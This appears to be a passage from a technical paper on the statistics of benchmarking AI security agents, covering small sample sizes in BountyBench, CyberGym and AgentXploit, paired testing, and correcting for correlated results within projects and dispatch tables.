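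Several published tests are smaller than this. BountyBench has 40 flaws. CyberGym's developers recommend a subset of ten tasks for cheap trials. With ten tasks, even 2 successes against 7 would give p = 0.07 if the two agents attempted different tasks. In *AgentXploit*, 22 of the 72 flaws come from a single project. On the other 50, AgentXploit succeeded on 24 and Codex on 14 in the first run. The gap is exactly 20 points, but Fisher's test gives p = 0.06. That test ignores the pairing between the two systems' results, which came from the same flaws.

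*On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* also points out that results for flaws from the same project tend to be correlated. The standard correction multiplies the required number of flaws by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of flaws per project and ρ is the correlation between their results. With five flaws per project and a correlation of 0.2, the requirement rises from 77 flaws to 139, drawn from 28 projects. Running an agent several times on each flaw gives a better estimate for that flaw but can't make up for having too few projects.

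The correction matters even more for lists of entry points. An agent usually finds all 20 handlers in a dispatch table or, if it misses the table, none of them. With a correlation near 1, those 20 handlers provide about as much evidence as one, so the evaluator should count the tables, routing files and other places where programs register entry points, rather than individual handlers.
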